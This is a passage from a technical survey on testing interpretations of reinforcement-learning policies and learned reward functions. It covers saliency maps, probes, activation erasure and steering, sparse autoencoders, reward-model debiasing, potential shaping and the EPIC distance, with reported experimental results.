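Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers used such maps to explain policies' behaviour. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them, all about agents playing Atari games. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of these three, researchers inferred from the maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. When they placed an extra pellet beside the route, the agent did not eat it. Other claims were hard to test, such as one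 that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the state of the game and drawing new maps. Besides gradient and blur maps, they used object maps, which are made by covering a whole object with the background colour.

The first explanation concerned Breakout, where agents often clear a column of bricks so that the ball can pass through and bounce among the upper rows. The map becomes bright around this tunnel, and a popular conclusion is that agents learn to aim at it. If aiming explained the brightness, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it faded when the experimenters moved the tunnel left and grew stronger when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, but this did not restore the pattern. The brightness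 evidently depended on where things were on the screen. The experiment compared maps and did not record where the agent sent the ball, so it undermines the evidence for aiming but does not show that the agent never aims.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues made four altered versions of the game, in which the displayed score reset to zero every few steps, showed random numbers, stayed frozen, or counted down from 3,000. The agent played worse, especially when the score jumped around, and often died early. But the display's brightness on the map changed over time in almost the same way in every version. The correlation between the change in the agent's reward and the change in brightness never exceeded 0.29 for any kind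 of map. The maps correctly identified the display as something that affects play, but they were almost no help in predicting which changes to it would make the agent play worse.

Enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached, so the third explanation was that the agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the object map ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. On the blur map, nearer enemies had a weak tendency to be brighter in ordinary play (−0.19 to −0.32), but moving the enemies had no consistent effect on their brightness (−0.13 to 0.13), so distance was probably not the cause.

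Maps work better for more modest claims. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the map scores within each object and averaged them over a fixed set of frames. Their main method for computing these scores passes the network's output score backwards and divides it among the inputs. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the total score with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20 per cent with A2C and PPO.

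Recolouring the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which were both faint on the maps, affected none of the agents. Three other mapping methods, including gradients and occlusion, showed the same heavy reliance on bricks.

Beylier and colleagues also added to Pong a second ball that earned no reward. The maps still gave this ball some weight, and agents sometimes went for it in a test where they could reach only one of the two balls. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences. In this experiment, the choice test rather than the map showed what the agents would pursue.

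### From a bright region to a goal

"The tunnel is bright, so the agent is trying to send the ball through it" depends on several premises, and each can fail separately.

| What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The map measures the region's effect on the output | Some maps show attention, the weights a network uses when combining parts of its input. A part can have a high weight and little effect on the output. |
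| The output would also respond to changes that can occur in practice | A blurred object is a distortion that the game would never produce, and a gradient covers only tiny changes. |
| The output depends on the object, wherever it appears | In Breakout, the brightness did not follow the tunnel. |
| The effect on single outputs carries over to behaviour | The Seaquest reward became noisy without the score, but policies trained on it still learned to play. |
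| The behaviour is directed at obtaining the object | The agent may be avoiding the object, like an enemy in Amidar, or using it as a cue, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. |

The last premise is especially hard to check from a map, because most maps discard the sign of the effect. In the grid world, visible goals lowered the learned reward. A map of gradient sizes would look the same if the goals had raised it by the same amount. A tester could easily take the bright goal squares as evidence that the reward was correct.

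A region can also look dark even though the output depends on it. An occlusion map covers only one region at a time, so redundant cues, such as the brake light and the falling speedometer reading, can both look dark.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim so that an experiment could refute it. The claim should include the concept that is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the resulting behaviour. For the tunnel, the claim would be that the bricks are bright because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball there. A tester can then move the tunnel and record both the map and the ball's path.

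### Shaping and clutter

Maps of rewards have an extra problem, because a reward can contain large terms that make no difference to the best policy. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the reward for each move is 0.2x′ + 0.8z′, where a prime marks a value after the move. Now add shaping with Φ = 5b, where b is the brightness of the background, and γ = 0.99:

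r = 0.2x′ + 0.8z′ + 4.95b′ − 5b

In the discounted total for a run, the background brightness of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the brightness of the starting state remains, and the policy can't affect that. Yet the gradient map assigns scores of 4.95 and 5 to the background and only 0.8 to z′, the feature that may do harm, so a tester would naturally investigate the background first.

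Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, simplify a reward before anyone inspects it. They search for a potential that makes an equivalent reward as simple as possible:

minimise over Φ: J( r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) )

J measures complexity. One version is the average size of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours rewards that vary smoothly. A small neural network can represent Φ. The method needs only the learned reward's outputs, so it works for any kind of reward model.

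They first tested this on rewards they had shaped themselves. In a 10 × 10 grid world, the original reward was 1 on the goal square and 0 elsewhere. Shaping it by the distance to the goal, or by random values, made it hard to recognise, but the search recovered something close to the original. The search also worked for a reward that favoured a particular path to the goal.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. In the grid world, rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy after the search, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. Rewards learned from demonstrations were further from the ground truth, and no potential could remove the difference. In MountainCar, the search made rewards learned from preferences considerably simpler, especially when the preferences came from a shaped reward, but some noise remained. The same search had produced clean results on shaped versions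 of the true MountainCar reward, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects errors in the learned rewards.

For gradient maps, Jenner and Gleave suggest making the gradients sparse instead of the reward, though they did not try it. In the example above, minimising the total size of the gradients would add a potential of −5b, which removes both harmless background terms. It would leave the 0.8 on z′, because a potential proportional to z can reduce that term only by adding a slightly larger term on z. We still couldn't tell from the resulting map whether the weight on z′ does harm in a particular environment.

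Shaping preserves the optimal policy but can make it easier or harder to find. A policy trained on the original reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified version, even though the two rewards are equivalent.

### Recent maps of robot policies

Researchers working on robot policies in 2025 and 2026 often used maps, but only some checked them. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents attention maps that are bright on grippers and target objects and faint on the background, and interprets them as showing "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Attention maps cannot establish what happens when distractors are added. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) is more cautious, finding that some network designs produce maps more tightly focused on the object and gripper, and offering these as qualitative illustrations alongside its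 measured results.

*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) uses maps to explain failures of the OpenVLA policy. When OpenVLA had to move a blue plastic bottle near a sponge, the map was often bright on a Coke can, an object common in its training data. It is plausible that the can caused the failures, since Xing and colleagues saw policies reach for a Coke can when told to move a spoon. But the maps come only from failed runs, and the can might be just as bright in successful ones. Removing the can and running the policy again would test the explanation directly.

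*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared attention maps with interventions on two robot policies, OpenVLA and π₀.₅. The maps looked reassuring, as the patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object 96 per cent of the time in OpenVLA and 63 per cent in π₀.₅. Attention also moved from one object to the next as the task progressed, for example from a stove to the pot that belonged on it.

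Replacing the target object with background lowered success by an average of 76 percentage points for π₀.₅ and 48 for OpenVLA, so both policies depended on the target. OpenVLA depended even more on seeing the robot's own body, since hiding it lowered success by 69 points. Masking the background also lowered success in every policy tested, although some of the loss may have come from the masked images being unfamiliar. When Shi and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, the policies often continued with the original task. A policy could therefore attend to the right object at the right moment without following the instruction.

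They also blocked attention directly to test whether the policy needs it. When π₀.₅ could not use the image while generating actions, its success fell to between 0 and 4 per cent on four groups of tasks. Blocking the text instead left success at 96 per cent or more on three of the groups, but reduced it from 93.5 to 39 per cent on the fourth, which consists of longer tasks. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that their attention analysis agreed with how the policies behaved. The analysis indicated that instructions contributed little to the actions, and when asked for a different visible object, every policy they evaluated mostly picked up the one it was used to in that scene.

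Two other papers combined masking with maps or internal measurements. *See like a Robot* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a policy that receives the 3D position of each image point. Masking and a separate analysis of the actions' sensitivity both indicated that the policy relied more on the positions of the target and the robot than on the background. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered the target object with the image's average colour and measured how much the activations in each layer of π₀.₅ changed. The change grew toward the middle layers and then shrank in the late layers, which are closest to the action. Analysing only the middle layers could therefore overstate how much the object influences the robot's actions.

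Zhang and colleagues compared their blur-based maps with attention maps and with maps based on the size of the network's internal signals. They altered irrelevant regions of the image in 1,000 runs and measured how closely changes in each map tracked changes in the robot's action. Across three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the blur maps, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for signal size. Some of this advantage is built in, because the blur maps are calculated from changes in the action. They are also slower, taking about 5 seconds each, while the policy chooses an action in 0.08 seconds.

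### Attribution inside language reward models

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested attributing a language reward model's score to parts of the network instead of parts of the text. Such a model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. Those activations are the sum of what each component of the network has added, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. To check whether the largest contributors also had the largest effect on the score, Nadaf ran the model on a preferred response, replaced each component's activations in turn with those from the rejected response, and recorded how much the score changed.

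The ranking of layers by contribution did not match the ranking by the effect of replacing their activations. For one pair of responses, the last three layers of the reward model Skywork contributed the most (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), but replacing activations had the largest effects in the first two layers (up to 30 points). Across three pairs, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for a second model, ArmoRM.

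The mismatch is understandable because a component's contribution measures only what it adds directly to the final sum. Replacing an early component also changes the input to everything after it, and other parts of the network can compensate for a change to a late component. Nadaf tested only one pair for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety), so the exact correlations may not hold for other texts. Still, a tester who tried to remove what the score depended on by disabling the components with the largest contributions could easily have chosen the wrong ones.

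## Reading features from a network's internal activations

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes between its input and its output. A probe can read a feature from these activations, such as whether the brake light is on. To find out whether the output depends on what the probe reads, a tester has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Fitting a linear probe

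*Progress Probes P²* (2026), a method for monitoring the robot policy π₀.₅ while it runs, uses the standard procedure:

1. Feed recorded observations into the network and save the activations, h, at each layer.
2. Label each observation with the value of the feature, z.
3. On part of the data, find the weights w and constant b for which w·h + b best predicts z.
4. Measure the accuracy on the rest of the data. For a robot, this should consist of whole runs, because neighbouring frames of one run are nearly identical.

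The weights w define a direction in activation space. Moving h along this direction changes the probe's prediction fastest, so it is the natural direction to use for later interventions.

A high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the main task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech. In the control task, it predicted a random tag that was fixed for each distinct word, which it could learn only by memorising the tags word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the main task minus the accuracy on the control task.

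A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task are weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

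Low selectivity can come from the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe fit random labels. If a layer clearly identifies each word, the probe can easily memorise a random label for each one.

The control also has to suit the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on language models' step-by-step reasoning, where a state's position in the chain alone helps predict the label. One of its controls therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Similarly, in robot runs, a probe for "the gripper is about to close" could score well by detecting how much of the run has passed.

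### Why a readable feature may be unused

A network need not use what a probe can read, as the object-counting network of Huang and Chang showed. Two activations are enough to see why. Suppose a learned reward receives x and z and computes

h₁ = x + z, h₂ = x − z, r = (h₁ + h₂)/2

The output is x, so z has no effect on it. Yet (h₁ − h₂)/2 equals z, so a linear probe can recover z perfectly. A control task would give no reason for suspicion, because the probe hasn't memorised anything.

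A network may depend on a feature even if a probe fails to detect it. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are each either 1 or −1, and the feature is whether they are equal. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a later layer could multiply the two activations and base the whole output on the product. A probe can also fail because it was trained on too few examples or reads the wrong layer.

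### Erasing a direction

To test whether the output depends on a feature, the tester can remove the probe's direction from the activations and let the rest of the network run. If p is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (p·h)p

In the example, p points along (1, −1), and the edit turns (x + z, x − z) into (x, x). The probe can no longer recover z, but the output is still x, so the test correctly shows that the reward does not depend on z.

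In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT's ability to predict words. Removing one direction is rarely enough to erase a property, so they fitted a classifier, removed its directions and repeated until no linear classifier could do better than guessing the most common label. A probe was 85 per cent accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, against 59 per cent for guessing. Erasing this information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94 per cent, while erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered it to 62 per cent. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much erasing the property harmed word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the layer they edited.

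Erasing a feature can also damage other information in the activations. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. For grammatical roles, such as subject and object, their method removed 738 of the space's 768 dimensions, and random removal did nearly as much harm. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared the method with gentler ones. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activations for that label and for the others. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT still predicted correctly after erasure. Before erasure, it predicted 94% correctly.

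| Property | Repeated erasure | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 9 | 5 | 79 | 94 |
| Detailed part of speech | 15 | 5 | 65 | 94 |
| Broad part of speech | 73 | 90 | 87 | 94 |

In the first two rows, repeated erasure did less harm than random removal, so the drop is not evidence that BERT used the property. With mean projection, erasing the property did more harm than random removal in all three cases. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results.

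More precise erasure doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. Suppose z = x in all the data used to fit the probe in the two-activation network. Then h₁ = 2x and h₂ = 0, so the probe learns to read z from h₁ alone. Erasing that direction reduces the reward to 0 for all such data, and the tester wrongly concludes that the reward depends on z. As a second check, Elazar and colleagues give the erased labels back to the network and retrain the later layers to see if performance recovers. This would not expose the mistake, because the labels for z also supply the value of x. Here too, only examples in which x and z differ would expose it.

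### Redirecting the maze-solving network

A tester can also change a feature's value instead of erasing it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did this with Langosco and colleagues' policy, which moves a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

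About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that were active near the cheese. To test whether the policy used them, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from other mazes, and recorded the most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, this action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the route mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

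Mini and colleagues then set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, which often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a successful probe would be, because the edit specified a location and the mouse tended to go there. The control was only partial, though. It was hard to steer the mouse to squares far from its usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels. The researchers infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

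In another experiment, the researchers computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A tester who had only tried adding it could have wrongly concluded that the policy did not depend on cheese.

### Probes and transplants in robot policies

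Some recent large-scale robot policies have activations containing readable information that has little influence on their behaviour. Jiang and colleagues fitted probes to the activations for the instruction's words in two policies, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, though this was easy because the object's name was among the words. Yet when the instruction named an object other than the scene's usual one, the policies mostly went for the usual one (in 86.5 per cent of trials for π₀.₅ and 96.5 per cent for GR00T). Language still had some effect on the policies. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered π₀.₅'s success on one group of tasks from 98 to 12 per cent.

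Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar mismatch. They then recorded a policy's activations during one task and transplanted them into the same policy during another. In simulation, π₀.₅ followed the first task's trajectory 99.6 per cent of the time, SmolVLA 52 per cent and GR00T N1.5 57 per cent. On a real arm, the transplant made π₀.₅ perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size led it to perform that task in 1 of 48 trials.

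When the experimenters moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm with transplanted activations still reached for the old position in all 50 trials. Without the transplant, the arm reached for the moved object. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates rather than a concept of the task. This conclusion is less certain because they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that generate actions, where the network has probably already converted the scene into a movement.

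Their edits to the part of the network that processes images and language are more informative about goals. In four of five policies, an edit at the positions of the instruction's words made the policy choose the right task again when the instruction was missing. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a named feature and labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder looks for candidate features without labels. It converts the activations h into a longer list of numbers, f, and then reconstructs h from that list. Training minimises

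‖h − Dec(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in f, and it pushes most entries to zero. Each input therefore activates only a few entries, and researchers try to name an entry by examining the inputs that activate it. For example, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes entries for a robot policy that become active when the gripper is about to close on a bowl.

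An entry's name is only a hypothesis about what it represents, and testing whether the output depends on the entry requires an intervention. *SteerAct* (2026) adjusts one entry per task and reports higher average success for two robot policies, though some results got worse. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single entry had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the concept and task combinations they tried, depending on the model. They attribute this to several entries carrying the same information, which is a version of the redundant-cue problem.

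### Suppressing style in reward models

The same interventions can reduce the biases that testers find by rewriting texts. In the simplest version, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's final activations separately for wordy and concise correct answers to the same maths questions, took the difference as the length direction, and erased it. An older model had favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones had penalised them, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Erasure reduced both biases without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It also reduced a bias against expressions of uncertainty. The method worked poorly on flattery and on preferences for the writing styles of particular language models, which suggests that no single direction represents them.

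In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to suppress a reward model's preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. The researchers measured how much more active each autoencoder entry was with Markdown, and favoured entries whose difference was large and consistent across pairs. They set the top 10 entries to zero, reconstructed the activations and ran the rest of the reward model on the result. One of the entries they inspected responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

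They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, where each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response. In easy pairs the correct response has better formatting, in normal pairs both have the same formatting, and in hard pairs the incorrect response has better formatting. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last row is for a simpler edit that subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every input.

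| Reward models | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

We should expect the lower score on easy pairs, because formatting no longer helps as much there. A reward model that ignored formatting would score about the same on all three kinds of pair. SteerRM reduced the gap between easy and hard pairs from 42 points to 30. Most of the gap remained, perhaps partly because of other differences in style. Passing activations through the autoencoders also changed the scores somewhat even when nothing was suppressed, so some of the effect may come from imperfect reconstruction.

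Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that removing a bias requires sparse features. Fein and colleagues' results count against this, since they removed several biases with plain directions without lowering accuracy. Their projection removes whatever amount of the direction is present, whereas Sun and colleagues' simple edit subtracts a fixed amount at each edited layer, even from plain text. In two models, this subtraction lowered accuracy on easy pairs to about 20 per cent and raised it on hard pairs to about 81 per cent, so it seems to have reversed the preference for formatting instead of removing it.

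Features that work in one reward model can reduce accuracy in another. When Sun and colleagues applied the entries they had found in a Skywork model to another model, Tulu, its accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent on hard pairs but fell from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent on easy pairs.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the weights in the final sum that gives a reward model's score, w·h + b. They first train an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder, and assign one of its entries to each named attribute, such as length, confidence or flattery. Natural differences between responses and deliberate rewrites teach each entry its meaning. For each attribute, they then compute C, the covariance between the activations and that entry, and change the weights to

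w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With λ = 1, the edited score no longer correlates with the attribute in the data, but the edit can distort the weight on a correlated feature. Suppose the learned reward is 0.2x + 0.8z, where x is the feature the designers wanted, and x and z each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Removing z with C = (0.5, 1) gives the edited reward −0.16x + 0.08z. This reward has no correlation with z, but it penalises x and still gives z some weight. BiasReducer limits such damage by choosing λ separately for each attribute, so that accuracy on held-out preferences falls by no more than a fixed amount.

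For a new dataset, BiasReducer selects the attributes that most affect the scores, without using preference labels. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models, in per cent. RRM trains the reward model further to make it less sensitive to such attributes.

| Benchmark | Unedited | RRM | One attribute edited | Several edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
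| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

Liu and colleagues gained 6.0 to 15.7 points on the three benchmarks when they edited one attribute along the covariance direction, but only 0.4 to 0.6 points when they edited it along the direction the decoder uses to reconstruct it. The covariance direction also includes features that occur with the attribute, so some of its larger gains may come from removing those features.

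High accuracy on hard pairs could also mean that an edit had reversed a preference for style, as the subtraction in the SteerRM experiment did. Liu and colleagues found some evidence against this when they trained two small language models with the original and edited versions of one reward model. With the edited version, answers were shorter on average (285 words instead of 331 for one model, 291 instead of 318 for the other), and an independent language model found less flattery in them. It rated their quality slightly higher for the first model and about the same for the second.

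## Distances between reward functions

A distance between reward functions compares the whole learned reward with a reference, usually the ground-truth reward, whereas probes and attribution maps examine one feature or one input at a time. The distance is a single number that can be computed without training a policy. Ideally, it is 0 when optimising either reward would produce the same behaviour, and it grows with the harm from optimising the wrong one, but ordinary measures of difference have neither property.

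### Why raw differences mislead

The size of the numerical difference between two rewards doesn't show whether they favour the same option. Suppose the ground-truth reward is x, which lies between −1 and 1. The reward 100x differs from it by as much as 99, yet both favour the highest x. The rewards 0.01x and −0.01x never differ by more than 0.02, yet the first favours the highest x and the second the lowest. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument against the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

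Potential shaping causes a similar problem. The background terms 4.95b′ − 5b would make up most of the raw difference between a shaped reward and the original, even though no policy can exploit them. Test accuracy does not depend on the reward's scale, but it covers only the situations in the test data.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

The discounted total for a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

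G = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γr(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Multiplying the reward by a positive number λ multiplies every policy's average total by λ, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) at the first step and γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] at the second, so the potentials of the states in between cancel, as the background brightness did. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

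added total = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which no policy can affect, so the best policies stay the same.

The cancellation also holds when an agent moves in a loop. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 0 in room A and 10 in room B. Moving from A to B earns a bonus of 9, and moving back one step later brings a penalty of 10, or 9 after discounting. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, single steps in a loop can carry a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping. A plain bonus for approaching a goal, with no matching penalty for moving away, can teach an agent to circle.

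Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, and that no other added term is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment.

The result has two limits. If runs end after finitely many steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and a high potential in one final state would reward the agent for finishing there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires Φ to be zero in every terminal state. The theorem also doesn't cover learning speed, and as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes, a badly chosen potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

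### Building the EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that is unaffected by scaling and shaping. EPIC converts each reward to a standard, or canonical, form and then measures how well the two forms correlate.

The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

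Lower-case letters stand for the transition under examination. S and S′ are states drawn independently from one fixed distribution, A is an action drawn from another, and E averages over these draws. To see why Φ cancels, substitute the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for R, and let m be the average of Φ over the state distribution:

| Term in the canonical form | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
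| γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | −γm + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S, A, S′) | −γ²m + γm |

The right-hand column adds up to zero. The formula removes both background terms from the reward 0.2x′ + 0.8z′ + 4.95b′ − 5b and leaves 0.2x′ + 0.8z′ minus its average. Jenner and Gleave had to search for a potential that simplified the reward, whereas EPIC needs only these averages.

The second step takes transitions from the coverage distribution, the set of situations on which the tester compares the two rewards, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between their canonical forms. The distance is

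D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores positive scaling and added constants, so rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping have a distance of 0. For rewards that depend only on the state, *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) skips the canonical form and uses the Pearson distance directly.

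In the two-feature example, the agent makes a single choice and no later state matters, so the canonical form only subtracts the average. If z = x throughout the coverage distribution, as in the training data, then 0.2x + 0.8z equals x and the distance is 0. If x and z vary independently with equal variance,

ρ = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.24, so D ≈ 0.62

The table repeats the calculation for other weights and adds the regret from optimising each reward in the square and on the disc.

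| Weight on x | Weight on z | Distance when z = x | Distance when x and z are independent | Regret in the square | Regret on the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.76 | 2 | 1.16 |

Partial coverage gives intermediate results. If x and z have a correlation of 0.9 in the sampled options, the distance to the reward 0.2x + 0.8z is only 0.18, and if the correlation is 0.5, the distance is 0.42. A tester who samples from recordings where the two features nearly always go together will therefore get a small distance even for a reward that puts most of its weight on the wrong feature.

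The distance also can't distinguish the square from the disc. It is 0.62 for both, because options spread evenly over either shape have uncorrelated features with equal variance, but the misplaced weight does harm only on the disc.

### The regret bound and its coverage condition

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let π_A be an optimal policy for reward R_A and π_B one for R_B. Measured by R_A, the loss from following π_B is

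regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of R_A, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies' behaviour. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. If one policy makes a transition 10 per cent of the time, and that transition makes up 0.1 per cent of the coverage distribution, K must be at least 100. If the transition is missing from the coverage distribution, no value of K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

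The bound holds for any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, provided K is large enough for that environment, but it can be very loose. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, ‖R_A‖₂ is 0.5, γ is 0.99, K is 100 and the distance is 0.01. The bound on regret is then 800, although no policy's regret can exceed 200. Covering all transitions equally guarantees a finite K, but K could be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a 10 × 10 grid with four moves. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering plausible transitions broadly and leaving out unlikely or impossible ones.

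### Path, Cliff and Mirage

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a 3 × 3 grid. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, so comparing policies trained on each would suggest that the rewards are equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to take a safer row, because the penalty for falling off the cliff is 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27. Another pair of rewards on the same grid looks very different but is equivalent after rescaling and shaping, so its EPIC distance is 0.

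For a larger test, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards from synthetic data generated with the true reward, and measured each one's distance from the true reward using coverage distributions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Scores are the policies' returns under the true reward, and less negative is better. AIRL is an inverse reinforcement learning method.

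| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Score, original maze | Score, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
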